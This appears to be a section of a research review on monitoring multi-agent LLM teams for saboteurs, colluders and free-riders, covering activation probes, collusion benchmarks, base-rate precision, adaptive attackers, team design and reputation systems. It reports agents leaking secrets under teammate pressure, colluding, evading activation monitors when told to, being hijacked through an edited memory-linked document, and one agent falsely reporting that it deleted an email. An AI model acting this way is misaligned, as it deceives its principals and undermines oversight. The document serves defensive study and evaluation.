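G-Safeguard, the graph-based detector from the last section, is designed for agents that exchange messages in rounds. Without rounds, it was barely better than flagging agents at random. AcMAS examines each agent separately, so the timing of messages matters little. It also doesn't require most agents to be honest, and its F1 stayed above 90% with half the agents compromised.

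The published precision of 93–96% fits the other figures best if about half of the scored agents were compromised, but the researchers describe attacks on at most 40% of a team. With a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 4%, precision would be only 56% if one agent in 20 were compromised.

AcMAS also tries to repair the agents it flags. It has the agent write its response again while shifting the activation towards the prototype:

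*h*(new) = *h* + *λ*(*μ* − *h*).

The correction strength *λ* rises from 0 at the detection threshold to 1 at a distance of 0.35. Correction cut the attack success rate from 85–91% to 2–5%. Teams still produced a final output in at least 96% of tasks, compared with 66–90% under defences that isolate suspected agents. At full strength, though, the formula replaces the activation with an average unrelated to the current question. The paper reports near-perfect task performance after correction on three datasets, so corrections this strong may be rare.

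### The moment an agent gives in

An agent can also start out honest and then misbehave under pressure from a teammate. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, gave one agent a secret, such as a password for deploying software, and told it never to share it. A second agent asked for the secret for up to 20 rounds. In one episode, the first agent refused four times, then posted the secret after its teammate described the request as a routine handoff. Qwen3-32B leaked the secret in 66 of 152 development episodes when the teammate asked for it, and in none when the teammate never asked.

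The probe uses the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the agent has written anything. Raghav set its threshold so that it flagged 5% of calls to the model in harmless development episodes. In new episodes, it caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret. With only 38 such calls, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. A language model that read the conversation without training on leaks caught 26% at a similar flag rate.

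Most of this advantage came from training. A classifier based on word counts and trained on the same calls reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with the probe's 0.98. A team on a commercial API could use such a classifier, since it needs only text and labels.

The warning also comes very late. The probe predicted only modestly well whether the agent would leak in this round or the next, and poorly whether it would ever leak. It flagged permitted disclosures too, so it seems to detect that the agent is about to share something, whether or not sharing it is allowed. If every alarm stopped the team, 64% of harmless episodes would end early, assuming 20 calls per episode and an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each.

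### Three pitfalls

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, checked what such detectors respond to. They reused the Core scenarios with committees of three to eight Qwen3-14B agents, which held four rounds of public discussion and a vote. Their main test compares 1,000 collusion attempts with 1,900 episodes without collusion, many of which contain agents that resemble colluders, such as honest agents that coordinate in private.

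Collusion is much easier to detect after a committee votes than before. A rule that flags a committee if anyone voted for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990 without access to a model, but it detected nothing before the vote. Language models that judged the transcript had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. According to Mohsin and Rahman, NARCBench scores its committees after the vote. Rose and colleagues also kept only runs in which both colluders had followed through, which makes the outcome an even better clue. The perfect scores on Core are therefore weak evidence that a probe could warn a team in time. Raghav's result avoids this problem because the probe runs before the agent writes its answer.

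**The probe detects the instruction.** In the earlier benchmarks, every colluder had received a secret instruction and no honest agent had, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the instruction, whatever the agent decided to do. To test whether this was happening, Mohsin and Rahman gave some agents the colluders' instruction plus a sentence saying that they had decided not to collude. These agents then refused in the private channel.

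A probe trained with Rose and colleagues' method scored an AUROC of 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers, no better than guessing. A reconstruction of AcMAS flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of honest agents that coordinated in private. It also flagged 19% of ordinary agents, far more than in the original tests. The reconstruction may be worse than the original, whose code is not public, or the task may suit AcMAS less. But poor tuning alone would not explain why it flagged colluders and refusers at almost the same rate.

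Adding refusers to the training data seemed to solve the problem only when the context included the instruction and the private messages. The researchers tested this by deleting both and scoring the same public messages again. The table gives AUROC for this probe and for a second one, trained on agents that all had the same prompt and chose whether to collude.

| Comparison | Probe trained with refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
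|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, full context | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents with the same prompt that joined or refused | 0.86 | 0.98 |

Removing the instruction also gives the probe unfamiliar input, which could explain some of the drop. Comparing only colluders who received the instruction avoids this problem. The probe trained with refusers flagged 90% of the episodes in which these colluders acted, and still flagged 59% of those in which they neither made a private deal nor voted for the target.

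**The public text contains little evidence.** In 57% of collusion attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, which helps explain why probes often look impressive next to monitors that read the conversation. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that used the option each agent had supported in every round. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 5% of attempts, while the probe trained with refusers caught 86%. Much of the probe's lead therefore comes from its access to the secret instruction.

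The 5% is not a ceiling for anything that reads the public discussion, although they treat it as one. At the same false alarm rate, a word-counting classifier caught 20% of attempts and a language model judge caught 25%. Tone and phrasing evidently provide some evidence beyond the option an agent supports. The silent attempts were also less dangerous than their number suggests. Only 19% of successful attempts were silent, which means that about 86% of the silent ones failed.

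### What the probes can still do

These pitfalls limit the probes to finding agents that have received a malicious instruction. This is useful when the defender cannot see the instruction, for instance because an attacker has hacked an agent or planted text in a tool's output. AcMAS was designed for such attacks, so its results may still show how well it detects exposure to malicious instructions. They don't show that it can distinguish an agent that obeys a planted instruction from one that ignores it.

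Rose and colleagues attribute Activation Alignment's success in Stego to the colluders' encoding and decoding of secret signals. But the two colluders also had different instructions from the honest players, which alone could make the four players' activations less alike. A new test that adds players who know the signalling scheme but refuse to use it would show which explanation is right.

Probes can also detect a goal that appears in no prompt. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned some agents on the replies of successful colluders, with the instruction to collude removed. These agents voted for the target 96% of the time. The probe trained with refusers separated them from agents fine-tuned on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995, even though its training data included no fine-tuned agents. At its usual threshold, however, it also flagged 21% of the episodes with the honest agents. The test covered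 only ten scenarios, and the probe may have responded to the style of the training replies rather than to a goal.

Detecting an agent's own decision remains much harder. The best version of the probe trained on free choices caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate, and adding more examples of agents that had joined did not help. Raghav's probe comes closer to detecting the decision itself, because it compares calls from the same scenario and round, all with a teammate pressing for the secret. But the text classifier scored similarly, which suggests that most of what the probe detects can already be inferred from the wording of the conversation.

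Probes also struggle to detect collusion that nobody has ordered. Rose and colleagues tested theirs in an environment where two agents review each other's work, but a bug stops them from sending enough of it for a proper check. They counted collusion in 229 of 480 rounds. Three of the five methods did no better than guessing, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.73. Some of these agents may have been careless reviewers, since only 2 of the 229 cases contained explicit talk of colluding. In another set of episodes from this environment, Mohsin and Rahman found that agents discussed the collusion openly. A word-counting classifier reached 0.89 on those episodes, while their probe did no better than chance.

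An agent may also try to hide its activations from the probe. When Mohsin and Rahman told all agents that a monitor was reading their internal states, and told the colluders to evade it, the probe's recall fell from 87% to 55%. All the scores had shifted downwards, so resetting the threshold recovered much of the lost recall. Mohsin and Rahman did not test agents trained to defeat the probe.

### Free riders and slow workers

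None of these four papers reports a test on free-riding or on an agent that delays the team with slow, correct-looking work. Their results suggest that a probe would detect the delaying agent more easily than the free-rider. Xie and colleagues' delaying agents had a hidden instruction to waste time, and a probe trained on similar instructions might well detect it. A model that holds back unprompted, as o3 did in Yadav and colleagues' information-sharing game, has no such instruction in its context.

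Free-riding also has no single moment that a probe could flag. A free rider may contribute slightly too little in every round, whereas an agent that leaks a secret does so in one call. A probe would have to combine weak signals from many messages, and false positives would accumulate over those messages too.

Researchers could build a proper test from the free-choice experiment by giving every agent the same prompt and labelling each one by what it then contributed. However, an agent can also contribute little because it lacks ability, so a probe trained on these labels might only detect less capable agents. Yadav and colleagues' automated versions of the game could help distinguish inability from unwillingness. Researchers would have to use open-weight models, which excludes o3.

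## How far the reported detection rates can be trusted

Most of the detection rates in the previous sections come from teams in which researchers planted a saboteur. Most teams in ordinary use presumably have none, so a monitor that looks accurate in these tests can be wrong about most of the agents it flags in practice.

### The base-rate calculation

Suppose a monitor has a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and 1% of agents are saboteurs. Among 10,000 agents there are 100 saboteurs, and the monitor flags 60 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest agents. Only 60 of the 555 flags, or about 11%, are correct.

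For a recall *r*, a false alarm rate *f* and a base rate *p*, the general formula is

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

In an experiment with one saboteur in every team of four, *p* is 25% and the same monitor has a precision of 80%. The table applies the formula to some of the published rates.

| Monitor | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision at a base rate of 25% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
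| Example above | 60% | 5% | 80% | 39% | 11% |
| AgentXposed, suboptimal fixation, layered teams | 77.5% | 7.5% | 78% | 35% | 9% |
| Bot-Mod | 67% | 9% | 71% | 28% | 7% |
| AcMAS, best published figures | 95% | 4% | 89% | 56% | 19% |

(The false alarm rate for AgentXposed assumes three agents per team.)

When saboteurs are rare, reducing false alarms raises a monitor's precision more than catching more saboteurs does. At a base rate of 1%, raising the example monitor's recall to 100% would increase its precision only from 11% to 17%, while cutting its false alarm rate to 1% would increase its precision to 38%.

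Nobody knows the base rate of sabotage or free-riding in real teams. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of single coding agents in which 8.1% of the main test runs contain a violation, such as leaking data or installing a back door. They consider this figure conservative. At that rate, about half of the example monitor's flags would be correct. Free-riding may be far more common than sabotage, since some models withhold help without being told to. If every agent in a team runs on such a model, the base rate could be close to 100%, and the developer should change the model or the incentives instead of trying to identify individual free-riders.

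Even at 11% precision, a flagged agent is 11 times as likely to be a saboteur as one picked at random, which may justify a second look at its work. That precision is too low to justify removing flagged agents automatically, because about nine in ten of them would be honest.

### Missing false alarm rates

Many papers leave out the false alarm rate, which a developer needs to calculate precision (the share of flags that are correct). Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers published between January 2021 and April 2026 and criticises security evaluations for reporting how many attacks a defence stops but not how often it flags legitimate behaviour. Chu considers a defence impractical if it stops 95% of attacks but has a 40% false alarm rate. If 1% of agents were saboteurs, only about 2% of that defence's flags would be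 correct.

Chu writes that most published evaluations omit false alarm rates, but does not say how many. The survey also includes few papers on defences, 18 according to one passage and 15 according to another. But false alarm rates are also missing from research on agent teams, for instance from the tests of G-Safeguard, STAR and the fishing-game monitors.

Reported detection rates can count false alarms as successes. Felicia and colleagues tested a monitor that uses 847 rules to search an agent's actions for suspicious patterns. It flagged 86% of the runs that contained a violation, but more than three quarters of these alarms came before the agent had done anything wrong. Only 23% came within three steps of the violation, about what random timing would produce. The monitor therefore gave a timely warning in only about 20% of the runs with a violation (0.86 × 0.23). The runs were written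 by GPT-4o and Claude 3 and are cleaner than real logs, so the exact rates may not hold in practice. But the same scoring problem affects any test that scores a monitor only on whether it flagged the right run.

### Saboteurs that follow a script

An agent that researchers have ordered to misbehave may be cruder than one that does so for its own reasons. For example, Kulshreshtha and colleagues told the greedy agent in the fishing game to use at least 200 units in total and to deplete the resource as quickly as possible. A self-interested agent would want the fish to last, and would probably take a little too much for a long time. A monitor that catches the greedy agent may miss this slower overfishing.

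Tests with prompted saboteurs can also understate how well a monitor would detect unprompted ones, because researchers tell some saboteurs to hide, while an agent that free-rides unprompted may not try to. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, simply contributed less to the pool. These tests therefore don't give a reliable upper or lower limit on a monitor's performance against unprompted saboteurs. A monitor that reads activations may also be detecting the instruction rather than the sabotage.

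In many experiments, including the cooking game of Heo and colleagues, all the agents run on the same model. Honest copies of one model tend to write alike, so a detector that looks for unusual messages can spot a saboteur more easily. In a mixed team, the same detector might flag an honest agent because it runs on a different model. But copies of one model also share blind spots, so teammates may overlook errors that another model would catch. As estimates for mixed teams, detection rates from single-model teams could therefore be too high for detectors that look for unusual messages and too low for defences that rely on teammates to catch errors.

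### Attackers that learn from failure

Most experiments also use an attack that does not adapt to the defence. Chu calls this the "oblivious adversary assumption" and notes that defences typically do worse when attackers can query the defended system and refine their attacks.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured attacks of this kind on single agents. One language model attacked another, read its response and tried again, while the defending model started afresh each time. The attack succeeded in 0–1% of cases in the first round and in 7.9–16.8% within 15 rounds. These figures alone don't show how much the attacker learned, because an attack that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 15 independent attempts about 14% of the time. But if an attacker can keep trying, a defender faces the higher rate whether or not the attacker learns.

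*ACIArena* (2026) tested attacks that spread malicious instructions through a team. Optimising the attacks against teams that already had a defence raised the success rate from 6.7% to 36.7% in AutoGen, from 3.3% to 13.3% in AgentVerse and from 0% to 10% in MetaGPT. These figures are all multiples of one in 30, which suggests 30 cases per team design. The increases for AgentVerse and MetaGPT would then be three cases each and could be due to chance. The increase for AutoGen, from two cases to 11, is much less likely to be due to chance.

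Neither experiment measured how well a monitor detects a saboteur inside a team. Both do show that a low success rate for a fixed attack is weak evidence of how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

### Short tasks and old models

Many tests use quiz questions or short programming exercises. A monitor can check such answers much more easily than a research report or a new software design.

Long projects also give a monitor more chances to accuse an honest agent. If it checks an agent 100 times and the checks are independent, the false alarm rate per check must be about 0.05% to keep the chance of any false accusation at 5%. Felicia and colleagues' runs average only 12.7 steps. None of the ten security benchmarks that Chu compares covers attacks that span several sessions, such as an instruction that an agent stores in memory and acts on weeks later.

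Many of the results also come from models released in 2024 or earlier, including the original results for AgentXposed and those for the Challenger and Inspector. Saboteurs that run on newer models could be easier or harder to detect. Finding out would require new tests, which could easily miss a real change if their samples were as small as AgentXposed's.

### What TAMAS covers

TAMAS, the benchmark by Kavathekar and colleagues, contains 300 attacks and 100 harmless tasks in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. Each team has four agents with different roles. The benchmark covers six kinds of attack:

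- **Direct injection** adds a malicious instruction to the user's request.
- **Impersonation** claims that someone in authority approved a harmful request.
- **Indirect injection** hides the instruction in what a tool returns.
- **A Byzantine agent** returns false, irrelevant or no results.
- **Contradicting agents** have similar jobs and deliberately give conflicting information.
- **Colluding agents** coordinate to carry out a harmful action.

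The table shows how often the attacks succeeded with the AutoGen framework, calculated as an average over ten models.

| Attack | Central coordinator | Agents take turns | Agents choose who goes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| Impersonation | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Indirect injection | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| Byzantine agent | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Contradicting agents | 10% | 23% | 14% |
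| Colluding agents | 4% | 13% | 3% |

Collusion counted as successful only if both agents used their malicious tools. At least one agent did so in 22% to 34% of cases on average, depending on the structure.

TAMAS doesn't include free-riding. The closest case is a Byzantine agent that returns nothing, but it is meant to disrupt the team rather than benefit from the others' work. Half of the attacks start with a bad request or tool output, not an uncooperative agent. Kavathekar and colleagues didn't test any defences, so the benchmark provides attacks for testing a monitor but no detection rates.

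The results for Byzantine agents are hard to interpret because the teams were unreliable even without an attack. On harmless tasks, they successfully used only 39% to 49% of the required tools on average. A GPT-4o judge was given the log and the identity of the Byzantine agent, then labeled whether that agent had derailed the task. With that information, the judge may attribute failures to the agent that would have happened anyway. The judge's labels matched human labels with an F1 of 80% for Byzantine agents and 75% for contradicting agents, compared with 100% for both kinds of injection. Running the judge on harmless runs with an innocent agent identified as Byzantine would show how often it attributes failures to the wrong cause.

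The researchers also tried an agent that used only persuasion, and it never succeeded, but the persuasive attackers in Luo and colleagues' quiz experiments imposed their answer on more than 60% of questions. Persuading an agent to take a harmful action may be harder than persuading it to change an answer. The success rate on one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to the success rate on another.

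### Two weeks in a live environment

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested six agents without a fixed script. They set them up with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and had email accounts, file storage and access to Discord, a chat platform. Over two weeks, 20 researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

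**An honest agent became a saboteur after a researcher edited a document linked in its memory.** The researcher had persuaded the agent, called Ash, to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could edit the document, and later added a "security test day" that called for Ash to try to get other agents to shut down. When reminded to check the document, Ash sent another agent a manipulative email to make it shut down. It also shared the constitution with a third agent without being asked. Most experiments fix which agents are bad at the start, so they can't show whether a monitor would notice such a change or trace it to an edited file.

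**Agents reported success when they had failed.** An agent named Ash agreed to delete a confidential email but had no tool to do it. It reset its local email program instead and claimed that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message in the online mailbox. A monitor that read only the chat would have had no evidence that the claim was false.

A researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages and ask follow-up questions. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Flux also set up a recurring task, with no end date, to check for new messages. In Xie and colleagues' tests, a team with a saboteur that caused delays used more tokens than this on six quiz questions, so a cap on token use might not have stopped Ash and Flux.

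Agents sometimes misidentified who had written a message. In another conversation, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself. Ash worked out what was happening but did not intervene. In a separate test, a researcher changed their display name to that of Ash's owner. In the original channel, Ash checked the account's ID and noticed the change, but it accepted the false identity in a new private channel. Many of the defences in earlier sections assume the defender knows who wrote each message.

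Agents also resisted some attacks. One agent recognised that another was complying with a manipulative researcher, and the two agreed on a safety policy. An agent refused instructions hidden in encoded text and images.

Shapira and colleagues looked for what could go wrong and did not estimate how often it does. Researchers prompted the failures described here, so these failures are not evidence that agents act against their teams spontaneously. They are most useful as cases to add to a controlled test.

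### A test protocol

A team that wants to know whether a monitor works for its own agents could run the following test.

1. **Start with healthy teams.** Run the monitor on many teams with no uncooperative agent, including some that mix models. If it raises no false alarm in *n* independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs. Also compare the teams' output with and without the monitor, since telling agents to look for culprits cost healthy kitchen teams about a third of their soups.

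2. **Add an honest but weak agent.** Give one role to a smaller model with an ordinary prompt. If the monitor flags this agent as often as a saboteur, it is probably detecting poor work. Other useful controls are an honest agent that correctly disagrees with its teammates and, for probes, one that receives a malicious instruction but refuses it.

3. **Hide the onset.** Let the saboteur cooperate until a randomly chosen step, vary its role, and keep both secret from whoever tunes the monitor. Run the same tasks without sabotage for comparison. Count any alarm before the onset as false. If *s*ᵣ is the first bad step and *s*ₐ the step at which the monitor raises the alarm, a detection is early enough when

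   *s*ᵣ ≤ *s*ₐ ≤ *s*ᵣ + *k*.

Felicia and colleagues use *k* = 3 by default, but *k* should reflect how quickly the team can respond. Evaluators should report early detections as a share of all sabotaged runs, including those the monitor missed. Free-riding may have no clear onset, so evaluators should record how much work or stock the team has lost by the time of the alarm.

4. **Let the attacker adapt.** Tell the attacker after each run whether the monitor caught it, and let it revise its approach. Keep the monitor's settings fixed. Report the success rate on the first attempt and within, say, 15 attempts.

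5. **Calculate precision for several base rates.** Use the measured recall and false alarm rate to calculate precision at base rates of 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 25%. At 0.1%, only about 1% of the example monitor's flags would be correct. If the monitor compares teammates with each other, its recall and false alarm rate may change with the number of saboteurs, so also run teams with one saboteur, two, and a majority.

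6. **Report each behaviour separately.** Test false information, delay, overuse of shared resources, withheld work and collusion as separate conditions. At a recall of 80%, a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires about 250 runs per behaviour. A monitor that catches 95% of threatening agents and 15% of free riders has an average recall of 55%, but a developer worried about free-riding needs to know the 15%.

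## Removing a suspect and designing teams that survive a missed one

When a monitor flags an agent, removing it may deprive the team of an honest member, but keeping it may allow further damage. Developers can often do better by designing the team so that a bad member can't do much harm or gains nothing by misbehaving.

### When removal pays

Suppose five agents vote on a yes/no question, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

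10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ ≈ 94.2%.

If one of the five agents is a saboteur that always votes for the wrong answer, the team is right only when at least three of the four honest agents are right, which happens 81.9% of the time. Removing the saboteur raises the team's accuracy to 89.6%, if a coin toss settles ties. A team of five honest agents that loses one to a false accusation has the same accuracy.

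| Team | How often the vote is right |
|---|---|
| Five honest agents | 94.2% |
| Four honest agents and a saboteur | 81.9% |
| Four honest agents, after a removal | 89.6% |
| Three honest agents and a saboteur, after removing the wrong agent | 70.4% |

Removing a saboteur therefore gains 7.7 percentage points, and removing an honest agent from a clean team loses 4.6. If the suspect is guilty with probability *q* and everyone else is honest, removal pays when

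7.7*q* > 4.6(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* has to exceed about 37%. If only 11% of suspects were guilty, as in the earlier example with a base rate of 1%, a developer who removed them all would lower the average accuracy of the flagged teams from 92.9% to 89.6%.

The threshold of suspicion for removing an agent rises to 60% if the developer knows that one of the five agents is a saboteur but isn't sure which. Removing the wrong agent then leaves the saboteur with a larger share of the votes, and accuracy falls from 81.9% to 70.4%.

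These thresholds apply to voting on questions where all errors are equally harmful. If a guilty agent could leak a password, it might be worth removing a suspect at a much lower level of suspicion. If the suspect has an essential role, removing it can do more harm than the saboteur does, as happened in Xie and colleagues' programming teams.

Replacing the suspect avoids most of this problem. A new honest agent brings the team to 94.2% whether or not the suspect was guilty, so the developer only has to weigh the cost of switching. Replacement works if the fault was in the suspect's prompt or memory, but a fresh copy of a faulty model would have the same fault.

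The developer can also add agents without identifying the saboteur. With six honest agents and one undetected saboteur, the vote is right 90.1% of the time, which is slightly better than finding and removing the saboteur from the team of five.

### When agents make the same mistakes

Real agents' errors are correlated, particularly if the agents run on the same model. Suppose that with probability *ρ* all the honest agents give the same answer, which is right 80% of the time, and that otherwise they answer independently. The correlation between any two honest agents' errors is then *ρ*. The table uses the lowest and highest correlations that *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* estimated for debating agents.

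| Correlation | Five honest agents | One undetected saboteur | Saboteur removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2% | 81.9% | 89.6% |
| 0.56 | 86.3% | 80.8% | 84.2% |
| 0.85 | 82.1% | 80.3% | 81.4% |

At a correlation of 0.85, five agents are barely better than one. The saboteur does less damage because the team had little advantage to lose, and removing it gains only about one point. The 37% threshold stays the same because the gain from a correct removal and the loss from a wrong one shrink by the same proportion. Adding two more honest copies of the same model would raise the accuracy of a team with a saboteur only from 80.3% to 81.5%.

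A developer can reduce the correlation by running agents on different models. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also caps the combined influence of agents that run on the same model, so that several copies do not count as independent sources. The cap requires an accurate record of which model each agent uses, and it does not help if different models make the same mistake.

### One malicious model among six

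Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Among Us*, measured how much damage a malicious model does when models work together in different ways. They started with five versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each fine-tuned for a different field, and added a malicious sixth. They made it malicious by prompting it, steering its activations, fine-tuning it on bad answers, or using reinforcement learning to reward bad answers. The models collaborated in four ways:

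- **Routing:** a router chooses one model to answer each question.
- **Text exchange:** the models debate or comment on each other's drafts.
- **Combined predictions:** the system combines the scores that the models give each possible next token.
- **Merged weights:** the system combines the models' parameters into a single model.

The table gives average scores out of 100 over ten datasets, calculated from the published results. The worst case is the most damaging type of malicious model for each method. The researchers tried prompting and steering only with routing and text exchange.

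| Method | No malicious model | Worst case | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing by a language model | 60.7 | 49.3 | −19% |
| Routing by a graph neural network | 54.5 | 36.4 | −33% |
| Debate | 57.8 | 54.2 | −6% |
| Feedback on drafts | 46.3 | 43.0 | −7% |
| Average of all predictions | 48.7 | 50.0 | +3% |
| Contrast between best and worst model | 43.8 | 40.6 | −7% |
| Merging only models that raise the score | 54.7 | 54.7 | 0% |
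| Merging all models | 61.1 | 58.2 | −5% |

(The paper's text lists somewhat different maximum losses, such as 21.7% and 35.0% for the two routers, but routing is the most vulnerable method either way.)

Routing is vulnerable because the chosen model answers alone. When the system averages six models' predictions, each has only a sixth of the influence. The contrast method lacks this protection because it relies on only two of the models. In one test, its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 56.5% to 22.0%.

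The selective merging method adds a model only if the merged result scores higher with it, so it doesn't require judging whether the model is malicious. On three of the ten datasets, its scores were identical with and without a malicious model among the candidates, which suggests that it left that model out.

However, averaging predictions requires models that split text into the same tokens, and merging requires models with the same architecture. Neither suits a team whose members do different jobs, so most agent teams have to rely on text exchange. Protection also weakens as the number of malicious models grows. With five in the pool, scores fell by 59% on the mathematics questions and by 88% on a test of whether models refuse requests they should refuse.

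### Does the group need a supervisor?

Yang and colleagues tested defences for routing and text exchange on five datasets. Without a supervisor, the language-model router chose randomly between its top two models, and the other router used its second choice when its confidence in the first was low. In text exchange, the models voted on which members to exclude. With a supervisor, an outside model scored every member's first answer and disabled the members with the lowest scores.

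On average, these defences "recovered" 95.3% of the original performance, where recovery is the defended score divided by the original score. The supervised versions did 4.5 percentage points better than the unsupervised ones. In one example, a malicious model lowered a router's score from 56.8% to 36.8%, and a supervisor raised it to 54.1%. This counts as a recovery of 95%, although the supervisor regained only 86.5% of the lost points. The undefended systems in these tests already scored about 85% by the same measure.

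The supervisor made the biggest difference for the language-model router. On the mathematics questions, a steered malicious model cut accuracy from 57.6% to 42.0%. Choosing randomly between two models raised it only to 45.9%, since the malicious model could still be one of the two. Using a language model as supervisor raised it to 60.7%.

Several supervised systems with a malicious model scored higher than their clean versions, which had no supervisor. In one case, the programming score was 64.3% with neither a malicious model nor a supervisor and 87.9% with both. Much of the supervisor's benefit must therefore come from choosing better answers in general. Testing it on clean systems would show how much, and how often it disables a useful member. A supervisor that ranks first answers would miss a saboteur that starts well and misbehaves later.

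### Reputation and the choice of partners

A reputation system records how agents behave so that others can use the record to decide whom to work with. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built one called RepuNet and tested it on 20 agents, half told to be self-interested and half altruistic. After each encounter, an agent writes a short assessment of its partner, scores it from −1 to 1, and decides whether to keep the connection. It can also gossip about the partner to other agents.

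They used three situations: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme, and investments in which the recipient can keep more than it promised. The table shows cooperation rates over the last five rounds.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
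| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Agents that exploited others lost their partners, so even most of the self-interested agents cooperated. The results were similar with three models in the prisoner's dilemma. Gossip added little, perhaps because about 90% of it was positive in the energy-saving test. A system that relies on warnings may therefore get too little information about bad agents.

Reputation deters free-riding and broken promises if partners can see them and the agent wants future partners. It also isolates an agent that doesn't care about its own payoff, but only after the agent has done visible harm. Ren and colleagues do not report testing agents that earn trust in order to betray it.

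### Spending a good reputation

The survey *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) calls this an on-off attack: an agent behaves well for a while, uses the trust to do harm, and may then start again. A common reputation formula shows why it works. After *g* good results and *b* bad ones, the score is

(*g* + 1)/(*g* + *b* + 2).

After 48 good results, an agent has a score of 98%. If it then sabotages 12 tasks in a row, its score is still 79%. An honest agent that is right 80% of the time would have the same record after 60 tasks, so the score can't distinguish the two. Giving recent results more weight would expose the attack sooner, but would also penalise honest agents for a run of bad luck.

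An agent can also earn its reputation on easy work. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) analyses a score that counts success at one skill towards another at a discount *β*. Suppose an agent has completed *B* tasks in an easy skill, with an average result of *o*, and none in the skill that matters. Its score for the new skill is

*βBo*/(*βB*) = *o*.

The discount and the number of tasks cancel out, so one easy success is enough for an agent to gain full trust. A developer could require several successes at the new skill itself. Limiting how much evidence an agent can collect would not help.

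Open systems are also vulnerable to fake ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains. A single top rating lifted the median agent's score above a trust threshold of 90 and cost $0.0027 to $0.055, depending on the blockchain. The reverse attack, called bad-mouthing, uses false ratings to ruin an honest agent's reputation. The developer of a private team can prevent both attacks by basing scores on test results instead of agents' opinions.

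MiniRep combines an agent's record with a check of its current answer, so a strong record alone isn't enough for a suspicious answer to be accepted. The check covers how well the answer agrees with the others, a small verifier model's assessment of it, and any signs of manipulation. The tests used ten agents, three of them malicious, and 100 tasks per dataset.

On competition mathematics, MiniRep was right 62.0% of the time under attack, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative. But its lead was almost the same without an attack (66.8% against 59.3%), so the current-answer check seems to help mainly by picking out good answers. In eight programming tests in which attackers first built up a reputation, MiniRep beat the best alternative five times, tied twice and lost once. It won by one to three tasks out of 100, which could easily be chance. The agents in these tests did not debate, so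 the attackers could not use their reputation to persuade the other agents.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared reputation with three other mechanisms. They told six models to maximise their own points in four games. In their prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and its partner gets 0. The other games were a three-player public-goods game, a trust game in which an investor relies on a partner to share the returns, and the traveller's dilemma, in which players gain by undercutting each other's price.

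**Repetition** keeps the same players together so they can punish defection later. The game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round. Two players who always cooperate can expect 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points each. A player who defects from the start against a partner that never forgives can expect 7 points, 3 in the first round and 4 in total from later rounds.

**Reputation** assigns random new partners each round and shows each player its partner's recent record. An extended version adds the records of the partner's earlier partners.

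**Mediation** lets players delegate their decisions to a mediator whose plan is public. A good mediator cooperates on everyone's behalf if all players delegate, and otherwise defects on behalf of those who did, so no player gains by staying out.

**Contracts** attach payments to actions. If a defector has to pay the other player 2 points, exploiting a cooperative partner earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, which is less than the 2 points for cooperating. Cooperation also becomes the better response to a defector.

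The agents themselves wrote and voted on the proposals for mediation and contracts. The table shows payoffs averaged over the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| Model | None | Repetition | Reputation | Extended reputation | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
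| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
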